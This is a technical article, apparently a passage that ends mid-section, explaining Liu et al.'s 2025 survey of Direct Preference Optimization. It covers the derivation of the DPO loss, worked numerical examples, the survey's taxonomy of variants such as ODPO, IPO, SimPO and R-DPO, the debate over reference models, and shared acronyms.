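# Liu et al.'s 2025 Survey of Direct Preference Optimization and Its Taxonomy

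## The survey and the DPO loss its categories come from

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labeled. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard method. RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO replaces both stages with one loss function that ordinary gradient descent can minimize.

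Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, in sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that it took until about the fall of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work well. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 followed, and then many variants of DPO, many of them one-line changes to the loss. Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 still used DPO in some form in late 2025, although Lambert now regards it as a way to get a solid model but not the best one.

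Shunyu Liu and eleven coauthors posted *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* on the preprint server arXiv on March 12, 2025. They sort about 170 works into four branches: data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property. This taxonomy is the first of their three stated contributions. The other two are an empirical comparison of DPO variants on standard benchmarks and a discussion of applications, open challenges and future directions.

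The survey may still be a preprint. ML Anthology's author page *Liu, Shunyu* lists 21 papers up to ICLR 2026, about half of them on reinforcement learning, but not the survey. This is weak evidence, since all 21 are conference papers and a long survey would more naturally go to a journal.

### Preference pairs, rewards and RLHF

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, because an annotator who could not write a good summary can usually pick the better of two. The labels can come from people or from a language model, and according to Lambert, most current DPO training uses the judgments of a strong language model.

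To learn from comparisons, both RLHF and DPO need an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

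The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two ways real preferences violate the model. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because different attributes decide each comparison, and no single set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Annotators also want different things, so a single hidden reward averages over their preferences. DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the assumption of a single hidden reward.

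RLHF usually has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses comes first. Developers then train the reward model, typically the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns high probability to the observed labels. In the last stage they train the language model itself, usually with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). The objective is the average reward of the model's responses minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. For a prompt $x$ from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the quantity to maximize is

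$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two distributions match. Beta sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

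Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those in its training data, and without a penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. Optimizing the policy is computationally demanding. Generating text involves discrete choices, which gradients cannot pass through directly, so developers use reinforcement learning, which requires keeping several models in memory and generating new samples throughout training.

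### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same objective and eliminates the reward model by algebra. Lambert writes out the steps in full.

**The best policy for a given reward.** Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

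This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses, and so is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, repairs that and adds only a constant that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are equal (Gibbs' inequality). The optimum is therefore

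$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If beta is 0.1 and one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second's by $e$, about 2.7. The formula is of little direct use because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, which is about $10^{450}$ terms for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens.

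**The reward in terms of the policy.** Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

**The cancellation of $Z(x)$.** The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not the response, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both rewards and cancels. The resulting preference probability contains two language models and no reward model.

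**The loss.** The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed preferences most probable. That means minimizing the negative log-probability of the labels. The formula is easier to read with a symbol for the log-ratio of a response, the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model:

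$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs in $\mathcal{D}$, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The implicit reward is beta times the log-ratio, and it takes the place of the reward model's score. The margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards.

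Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, discarding $Z(x)$ does not restrict the rewards that DPO can learn. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy, and each family of such functions includes one of the form beta times a log-ratio.

The equivalence with RLHF is limited because it relates the optimal solutions of the two problems, not the paths that training takes toward them. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum and does not actively restrain the policy during training, which they think helps explain why DPO overfits more easily than PPO. They also cite a theoretical result that DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only if its data cover the responses that every candidate policy might produce, whereas online reinforcement learning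 needs coverage only of the optimal policy's responses. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also treats the equivalence as conditional on an implicit assumption.

### A worked example

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy then gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does ($e^2$), and the rejected response about a twentieth ($e^{-3}$). Multiplying the log-ratios by beta gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62, so the policy implies a 62% chance that an annotator prefers the chosen response. The loss on this pair is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.474.

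At the start of training, the policy is usually identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The loss falls when the gap between the log-ratios widens in favor of the chosen response, whether the chosen response's probability rises, the rejected response's falls, or both. The loss depends only on this gap, not on the absolute levels. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 have the same gap of 5 and hence the same loss of 0.474, even though the chosen response has only 37% of its original probability. Liu and colleagues discuss this outcome as likelihood collapse.

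Raising beta to 0.5 in this example, with the same log-ratios, gives a margin of 2.5, a probability of 0.92 and a loss of 0.079. With beta at 0.1, the gap between the log-ratios would have to be 25 instead of 5 to reach the same loss. A small beta therefore allows, and in effect rewards, much larger departures from the reference model.

The gradient of the loss, which determines each training step, has a simple form. For one pair it is

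$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $m$ is the margin. Following it downhill pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down, with a weight $\sigma(-m)$ that is larger when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. In the example the weight is 0.38, and with the two log-ratios swapped it would be 0.62. The weight is important in practice: Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the language model degenerate.

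For each pair, the DPO loss uses four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under the model being trained and under the reference model. The reference model never changes in standard DPO, so developers can compute its two log-probabilities in advance. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half.

### How the four branches relate to the loss

Liu and colleagues trace their four branches to components of the DPO loss. They explain the connection for the constraint mechanism branch, which they derive from the KL constraint in RLHF. The table's matches for data strategy and learning framework are inferred from the contents of each branch.

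| Branch | Contents | Corresponding part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data strategy | Quality of the preference data, form of the feedback, granularity of the labels | The examples $(x, y_w, y_l)$ |
| Learning framework | Offline, online and active learning; multi-objective and self-play learning | The fitting of the policy: the source of the examples in $\mathcal{D}$ during training, and the goal of the minimization |
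| Constraint mechanism | Reference model, divergence penalty, safety constraints | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, beta and the log-ratios that follow from the KL penalty |
| Model property | Distribution shift, length bias, likelihood collapse, alignment tax | None |

Some of the categories match the loss only loosely. Data strategy and learning framework both concern the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the formula has no symbol that separates a fixed dataset from one that grows during training. A workable distinction is that data strategy covers what an example contains, while learning framework covers where examples come from and what the policy should achieve with them. Safety constraints also fit awkwardly because the original loss has no term for harmful output.

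A more serious gap is that the taxonomy has no branch for the function applied to the margin. In DPO this function is the negative log-sigmoid, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and replacing it is one of the most direct ways to alter DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO), for instance, uses a squared error instead and trains on the same kind of pairs as DPO, but Liu and colleagues place it in data strategy, under pair-wise feedback.

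Raheja and Pochhi divide the field differently, along three axes: the preference model, the regularization that limits movement away from the reference model, and the data distribution. IPO's squared error falls under the preference model, and the choice between offline and online learning falls under data. Their scheme stays closer to the DPO loss formula than the survey's, but covers less of topics such as annotation noise and the labeling of single reasoning steps.

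They also have no axis for the behavior of the trained model. They explain its failures by choices on the three axes, attributing likelihood collapse, for example, to the limits of offline data. Model property differs from the other branches in Liu and colleagues' taxonomy because it covers the results of a developer's choices about preference data, training procedure and beta. These results, such as response length and the loss of general ability (the alignment tax), can be measured only after training.

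The model property branch contains methods as well as observations, because Liu and colleagues list remedies alongside each problem. These remedies change the data, the training procedure or the loss, so some methods appear more than once. For example, SimPO (simple preference optimization) is in constraint mechanism because it drops the reference model, and in model property because it averages log-probabilities over the length of a response.

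## The three branches on training: data, learning framework and constraints

Shunyu Liu and colleagues divide the three branches on training into 20 categories. The table lists one method from each category and how it changes standard DPO.

| Branch and group | Category | Method | What it alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: quality | Heterogeneity | GRPO (group robust preference optimization) | Minimizes the loss for the worst-off group of annotators, not the average loss |
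| | Distinguishability | ODPO (DPO with an offset) | Requires a larger margin when the chosen response is much better |
| | Noise | rDPO (robust DPO) | Adjusts the loss to counter bias from mislabeled pairs |
| Data: feedback | Point-wise | KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) | Learns from single responses labeled good or bad |
| | Pair-wise | IPO (identity preference optimization) | Replaces the negative log-sigmoid with a squared error |
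| | List-wise | LiPO (listwise preference optimization) | Learns from a ranking of several responses |
| Data: granularity | Token | TDPO (token-level DPO) | Converts preferences between responses into token-level rewards and adds a forward KL constraint |
| | Step | Step-DPO | Compares single reasoning steps |
| | Sentence | Original DPO | Nothing (it compares whole responses) |
| | Turn | DMPO (direct multi-turn preference optimization) | Constrains the states and actions an agent visits, and normalizes for the number of turns |
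| Learning: paradigm | Offline | ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | Merges SFT and preference training into one stage |
| | Online | OAIF (online AI feedback) | Replaces the fixed dataset with new responses that a language model judges |
| | Active | APL (active preference learning) | Asks annotators only about the most informative examples |
| Learning: objective | Multi-objective | MODPO (multi-objective DPO) | Trains on one goal after another, with a margin term that protects earlier goals |
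| | Self-play | SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) | Uses the model's own earlier responses as the rejected ones |
| Constraint: reference model | Reference-free | SimPO | Replaces the log-ratio with average log-probability per token |
| | Dynamic reference | Gorbatovski et al. | Updates the reference model during training |
| Constraint: divergence | Diversity | f-DPO | Replaces the reverse KL divergence with other divergences |
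| | Generalization | Huang et al. | Uses the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large departures more heavily |
| Constraint: safety | Safety | SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimization) | Optimizes the policy under an explicit safety constraint |

### Data strategy

Standard DPO treats every preference pair alike, regardless of who labeled it or how much the two responses differ in quality. Averaging over all annotators favors the majority, so GRPO concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Methods for noisy data deal with labels that are wrong. The two problems can be hard to tell apart. If one annotator in ten disagrees with the rest, the label may be a mistake or a minority view, so a method that discounts such labels as noise also discounts minority views.

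KTO does not need preference pairs, so it can use data such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It compares each response's implicit reward with a baseline, which is beta times the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model, and passes the difference through a sigmoid. The loss falls as a good response's reward rises relative to the baseline or a bad one's drops. Because the sigmoid is flat at both ends, responses with rewards far from the baseline have little influence on training. DPO instead gives the most weight to the pairs it ranks most wrongly, some of which may be mislabeled.

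IPO keeps the pairs but sets a target for the gap between the two log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The gap in the earlier worked example was 5, which is also the IPO target when $\tau$ is 0.1, so the IPO loss is zero and the pair contributes no gradient. A gap of 25 would reduce the DPO loss to 0.079 but raise the IPO loss to 400. The DPO loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes, and IPO's fixed target is meant to prevent the resulting overfitting.

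LiPO extends the comparison to a ranked list. Its main version weights each pair of responses by how much their order affects a ranking metric.

The granularity categories differ in how precisely a label locates an error. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven. Original DPO lowers the probability of the whole solution relative to a correct one, including the six good steps, whereas Step-DPO compares only the faulty step with a correct alternative. However, finer labels require someone to decide where one step ends and the next begins, and optimizing each step separately can make the whole less coherent. Turn-level methods can also penalize good turns in a failed conversation. The name "sentence-level" is misleading because Shunyu Liu and colleagues use it for complete responses, although one method in that category, FactAlign, does assess individual sentences.

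### ODPO: an offset for each pair

A chosen response may be slightly better worded than the rejected one, or it may be harmless where the other is toxic. DPO receives the same label in both cases. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add the missing information by subtracting an offset $\Delta_r$ from the margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(m-\Delta_r)\big], \qquad \Delta_r = \alpha\, f\big(\mathrm{score}(x,y_w)-\mathrm{score}(x,y_l)\big)$$

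The scores come from human ratings or an automatic classifier, $f$ is an increasing function, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. When $\alpha$ is zero, ODPO reduces to DPO.

The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each reward and preferring the response with the higher total. The ODPO expression $\sigma(m-\Delta_r)$ is then the probability that the chosen response's total exceeds the rejected response's by more than $\Delta_r$.

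In the worked example, an offset of 0.3 cuts the margin from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the loss from 0.474 to 0.598. The weight on the pair's gradient rises from 0.38 to 0.45, so training pushes the two responses apart more strongly and for longer.

Amini and colleagues use the logarithm for $f$ in their main experiments. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so ODPO can also require less than DPO. With $\alpha$ at 1, a difference of one point on a seven-point human rating scale gives an offset of zero, two points give 0.69 and six points give 1.79. Classifier probabilities never differ by more than 1, so their offsets are never positive. A difference of 0.2 gives an offset of −1.61, which would lower the loss in the example to 0.114. With such scores, ODPO requires no more than DPO for clear cases and less for near-ties.

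Amini and colleagues tested this on three tasks. For sentiment and toxicity control, they trained many models at different values of beta and looked for the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence from the starting model. ODPO produced all of the best trade-offs in four of the six comparisons, and 66% and 57% of them in the other two. With 8,000 or 9,000 toxicity pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came closer to ODPO.

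The summarization result is weaker. At five sampling temperatures, GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summaries to DPO's 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. With only 100 test prompts, only the 62% differs clearly from an even split. The largest model had 6 billion parameters, and the method needs scores that many preference datasets lack.

### Learning framework

The offline category covers training on a dataset collected in advance, but Shunyu Liu and colleagues use it loosely. They include methods that present pairs in order of difficulty, methods that combine SFT with preference training, and two methods, Linear Alignment and ICDPO, that involve no fine-tuning.

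ORPO combines the stages by adding a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}\right)$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the typical probabilities per token in the chosen and rejected responses, calculated by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities and taking the exponential. The first term trains the model to reproduce the chosen response, and the second raises its odds relative to those of the rejected one. For average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.2, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.30, the odds are 0.82 and 0.43, and the loss is 0.8 plus 0.42 times $\lambda$. The formula does not use a reference model.

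In *SimPO* (2024), Meng, Xia and Chen compared DPO with eight other methods on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge a model's responses to 805 prompts against GPT-4 Turbo's own. IPO, KTO and ORPO all had lower length-corrected win rates than DPO in all four training setups. Meng and colleagues tuned every method and concluded that many variants offer no practical advantage over standard DPO.

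Online learning changes the source of the data. A fixed dataset often contains responses from other models, and even a good match at the start deteriorates as training changes the policy. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, replace the fixed pairs with a loop:

1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
2. Ask a language model, the judge, which response is better. Present the responses in both orders and average the scores, because judges can favor a position.
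3. Compute the DPO loss on the new pair and update the policy.
4. Repeat with the updated policy.

In principle, the policy's parameters affect both the loss and which responses are compared. OAIF leaves the second effect out of the gradient and treats each new pair as fixed data. A training step therefore works as in offline DPO, and the same loop can use other losses, including IPO.

The judge can be stronger than the model in training. Guo and colleagues used a large version of Google's PaLM 2 to judge a very small one. Developers can also change the training goal by rewriting the judge's instructions. When Guo and colleagues asked for shorter responses in those instructions, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and quality remained above that of the SFT model. In tests of three losses, human raters preferred the online versions to the offline ones about 66% of the time.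 However, the offline versions learned from human labels rather than the judge's, so fresh responses may not explain the whole gain.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticizes OAIF for reducing the judge's assessment to a binary label and for using losses designed for offline data. Amini and colleagues make the first of these criticisms of DPO too. Since OAIF's judge already produces scores, a developer could in principle use them to set an ODPO offset.

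Active learning aims to reduce the cost of labeling. APL selects prompts on which the model's predictions are uncertain, then selects pairs of responses by how certain the preference is under the model's implicit rewards. SPIN needs no new labels because it treats human-written responses as chosen and responses from the model's previous iteration as rejected. The training signal therefore fades as the model comes to match the human responses, whose quality limits what the method can achieve.

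MODPO handles several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by adding a margin term to the loss. ODPO and SimPO also use margin terms, but the taxonomy sorts methods by purpose, so the three fall in three different branches despite their closely related formulas.

### Constraint mechanism

Standard DPO keeps the reverse KL divergence used in RLHF. This measure penalizes a policy for producing responses to which the reference model assigns low probability, but only lightly for no longer producing responses to which it assigns high probability. The policy can therefore concentrate on a few good answers. f-DPO lets developers trade some alignment performance for diversity by choosing other divergences. One option is the forward KL divergence, which penalizes such omissions more.

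The chi-squared divergence addresses a different problem, over-optimization on limited data. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the policy and the reference model, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus 1. A response that has become 100 times as probable counts for 4.6 in the first average and 99 in the second. The chi-squared divergence therefore penalizes extreme departures from the reference model much more heavily.

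Gorbatovski and colleagues deal with over-optimization by updating the reference model with the current policy's parameters during training, so the policy can keep improving without moving far from its reference model. SACPO instead treats alignment as a constrained optimization problem and uses DPO to train the model under an added safety constraint.

SimPO removes the reference model altogether. Meng and colleagues observe that DPO trains on log-ratios, but a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities, with no reference model involved. The two can disagree. Among training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half still had a higher average log-probability for the rejected response. SimPO uses this average directly as the reward:

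$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a_\theta(x,y_w)-a_\theta(x,y_l)]-\gamma\big)\Big], \qquad a_\theta(x,y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $a_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token, $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $\gamma$ is a target margin, the same for every pair. Without the division by length, long responses would start at a disadvantage because every extra token lowers the total log-probability, and training would have to inflate the probabilities of long chosen responses to compensate.

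With the averages from the ORPO example, −0.8 and −1.2, a beta of 2 and a target margin $\gamma$ of 1, the rewards are −1.6 and −2.4, a difference of 0.8. Subtracting the target margin leaves −0.2, which gives a loss of 0.798, compared with 0.371 without the margin. The chosen response already has the higher reward, but the averages would have to differ by 0.5 instead of 0.4 to reach the target. In SimPO, beta only scales the rewards and does not tie the policy to a reference model, so its usual values of 2.0 to 2.5 are not comparable with DPO's 0.1.

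SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. Meng and colleagues also removed each component in turn. For a Mistral 7B model that had received SFT but no earlier preference training, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% |
| SimPO without the target margin | 16.8% |
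| DPO | 15.1% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% |

The savings in computation are modest. SimPO cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saving at 70 to 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, but that estimate assumes developers keep the reference model loaded instead of computing its log-probabilities in advance.

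### The dispute over the reference model

Yixin Liu, Pengfei Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, defend the use of a reference model. They first varied beta, which controls how closely the trained model is tied to the reference model and which earlier projects had set at 0.1. On AlpacaEval 2, a Mistral 7B model scored 14.0% at 0.1, 16.3% at 0.01 and 12.4% at 0.005. A Tülu 2 model did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005. Loosening the tie helped up to a point, but an extremely low beta damaged both models.

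They then replaced the log-ratio with two other rewards, and neither did better than DPO with a well-chosen beta. One uses the response's probability given the prompt and needs no reference model. The other uses the prompt's probability given the response, which is equivalent to keeping a reference model that never sees the prompt, although Shunyu Liu and colleagues describe both rewards as reference-free. DPO with a tuned beta also outperformed ORPO, the opposite of what ORPO's developers had reported.

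These findings conflict with SimPO's less than they appear to, because Yixin Liu and colleagues removed the reference model without adding another form of regularization, whereas SimPO adds length normalization and a target margin. When Meng and colleagues removed length normalization, SimPO performed worse than DPO. The results suggest that the reference model improves training but that other terms can provide much of the same benefit. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's policy stayed fairly close to its starting point, which they attribute partly to a small learning rate and varied data. They acknowledge that, without an explicit constraint, a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

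A better reference model is another option. Yixin Liu and colleagues found that a stronger one could improve DPO, but only if it resembled the model being trained. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) identify a limit to this approach, which is that DPO can reduce a pair's weight too early when the reference model favors the rejected response. Suppose the reference model favors that response by 3 units of log-probability, and training has reduced the policy's preference for it to 1 unit. With beta at 1, DPO computes a margin of +2 and gives the pair a weight of only 0.12, although the policy still favors the wrong response. About 45% of the pairs in their training data had this problem even with a reference model trained by SimPO.

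Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, ignores the reference model's preference when it is wrong and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In the example, the weight rises to 0.73. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks. Two other recent papers also keep the reference model. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) combines several reference models, and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) penalizes the response that the reference model would produce if it always chose the most probable next token.

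In *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) question the theoretical basis for the reference model's role. DPO's equivalence with RLHF comes from an idealized optimization problem, and they argue that the constraints developers inevitably impose during training can obscure this equivalence. They rederive DPO from a Gaussian estimation problem, and this derivation remains valid under such constraints. If they are right, the derivation from RLHF is a weaker reason to keep the log-ratio than it first appears, and whether to keep it depends more on experiments like those above.

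### Shared acronyms

Readers who look up a method by its acronym can easily find the wrong one. Seven acronyms in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* refer to more than one method:

| Acronym | Methods and where they appear |
|---|---|
| CPO | Chain of preference optimization (step-level); contrastive preference optimization (offline, reference-free); controllable preference optimization (multi-objective) |
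| SPO | Sequential alignment to several preferences (multi-objective); self-play preference optimization (self-play); soft preference optimization (generalization) |
| GRPO | Group robust preference optimization (heterogeneity); group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm |
| GPO | Optimization with a general preference model (point-wise); generalized preference optimization (generalization) |
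| APO | Accelerated preference optimization (online); anchored preference optimization (likelihood collapse) |
| ADPO | DPO with active queries (active); adversarial DPO (safety) |
| D2PO | DPO with temporal decay (token-level, length bias); discriminator-guided DPO (online) |

Several other names differ only in a capital letter or a hyphen. fDPO filters training data, while f-DPO changes the divergence. rDPO handles noisy labels, RDPO adds written rationales and R-DPO penalizes length. sDPO divides the dataset into stages, while SDPO compares segments of a conversation. These similar names may have caused an error in the survey, whose dynamic-reference category cites a method called M-DPO but gives the reference for mDPO, a paper on multimodal models.

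Newer papers have added to the confusion by reusing acronyms. *MDPO* (2025) presents a multi-granularity method for mathematical reasoning, while *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* uses the same acronym for a method with several reference models. Yuan and colleagues shorten Hybrid-DPO to HyPO, which Shunyu Liu and colleagues already list as the name of a method that combines offline and online data.

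## The branch on model properties and the survey's benchmark test

Shunyu Liu and colleagues divide the model property branch into two groups. Distribution shift and length bias are "generation" properties, which appear in the text a model produces. Likelihood collapse and the alignment tax are "optimization" properties, which concern how training affects the model's probabilities and its other abilities.

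### Distribution shift

DPO's implicit reward is much less reliable for responses unlike those in the preference data. The survey cites Lin and colleagues, who found that this reward handles unfamiliar data worse than a separately trained reward model. Training can therefore make responses that nobody has rated more likely, along with good responses in the data. The usual remedy is online training.

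The category also covers preference drift, the change in people's preferences over time. Ordinary DPO treats outdated and recent labels alike, whereas NS-DPO gives recent labels more weight. Drift is largely separate from the mismatch between model and data. Fresh samples from the model reduce that mismatch, but they don't help with drift unless the judge's preferences are also up to date.

### Length bias

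Annotators slightly prefer longer answers, and DPO magnifies this tendency. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two standard datasets. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue dataset, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summarization dataset. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lowering beta made the answers even longer.

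Their remedy, R-DPO, charges a price per token. Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective, where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens, and repeat the derivation of DPO. The result adds one term to the margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)\big]$$

The sign is right even though a longer chosen response lowers the loss, because the lengths are fixed in the data and training cannot change this term. The term only affects how strongly each pair influences the model. The model learns less from pairs in which length could explain the preference and more from pairs in which the annotator chose the shorter response. Suppose the margin is 0.5, as in the earlier worked example, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the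 sum inside the sigmoid rises to 1.0 and the weight on the pair's gradient falls from 0.38 to 0.27. If it is 50 tokens shorter, the sum falls to zero and the weight rises to 0.50.

R-DPO is ODPO with an offset based on length instead of quality, so this branch also includes a method that adds a margin term to the loss.

With the penalty, response lengths stayed close to those of the SFT model. At a given beta, the penalty made no significant difference to how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. But when Park and colleagues compared models with equally long answers, low-beta models with the penalty had win rates nearly 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries than models trained at a beta of 0.5. The benefit was smaller in Meng and colleagues' tests on 7B and 8B models. R-DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in three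 of four setups, but by at most 2.3 percentage points.

Other methods change how the loss weights tokens. SimPO averages their log-probabilities, and LD-DPO gives less weight to the part of the longer response that exceeds the length of the shorter one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced LD-DPO, reports better performance with outputs 10% to 40% shorter.

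### Likelihood collapse

Both log-ratios can fall without raising the DPO loss. The table compares the log-ratios from the earlier worked example with a collapsed pair. In both cases, beta is 0.1 and the margin is 0.5.

| Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | Chosen response's probability relative to the reference model | DPO loss | DPO-Positive loss ($\lambda=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −3 | 7.4 times | 0.474 | 0.474 |
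| −4, −9 | 0.018 times | 0.474 | 0.644 |

*DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO on test data and finds that the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls.

The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may be worse. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes experiments with a single prompt and one-token responses. When the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the chosen one. The paper also notes that a fall in the chosen response's probability is not necessarily a problem. It would do no harm if the probability went to better responses. Likelihood displacement, the paper's term, requires only that the chosen response become less likely, while Shunyu Liu and colleagues define likelihood collapse as a fall in the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses.

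DPO-Positive, by Pal and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

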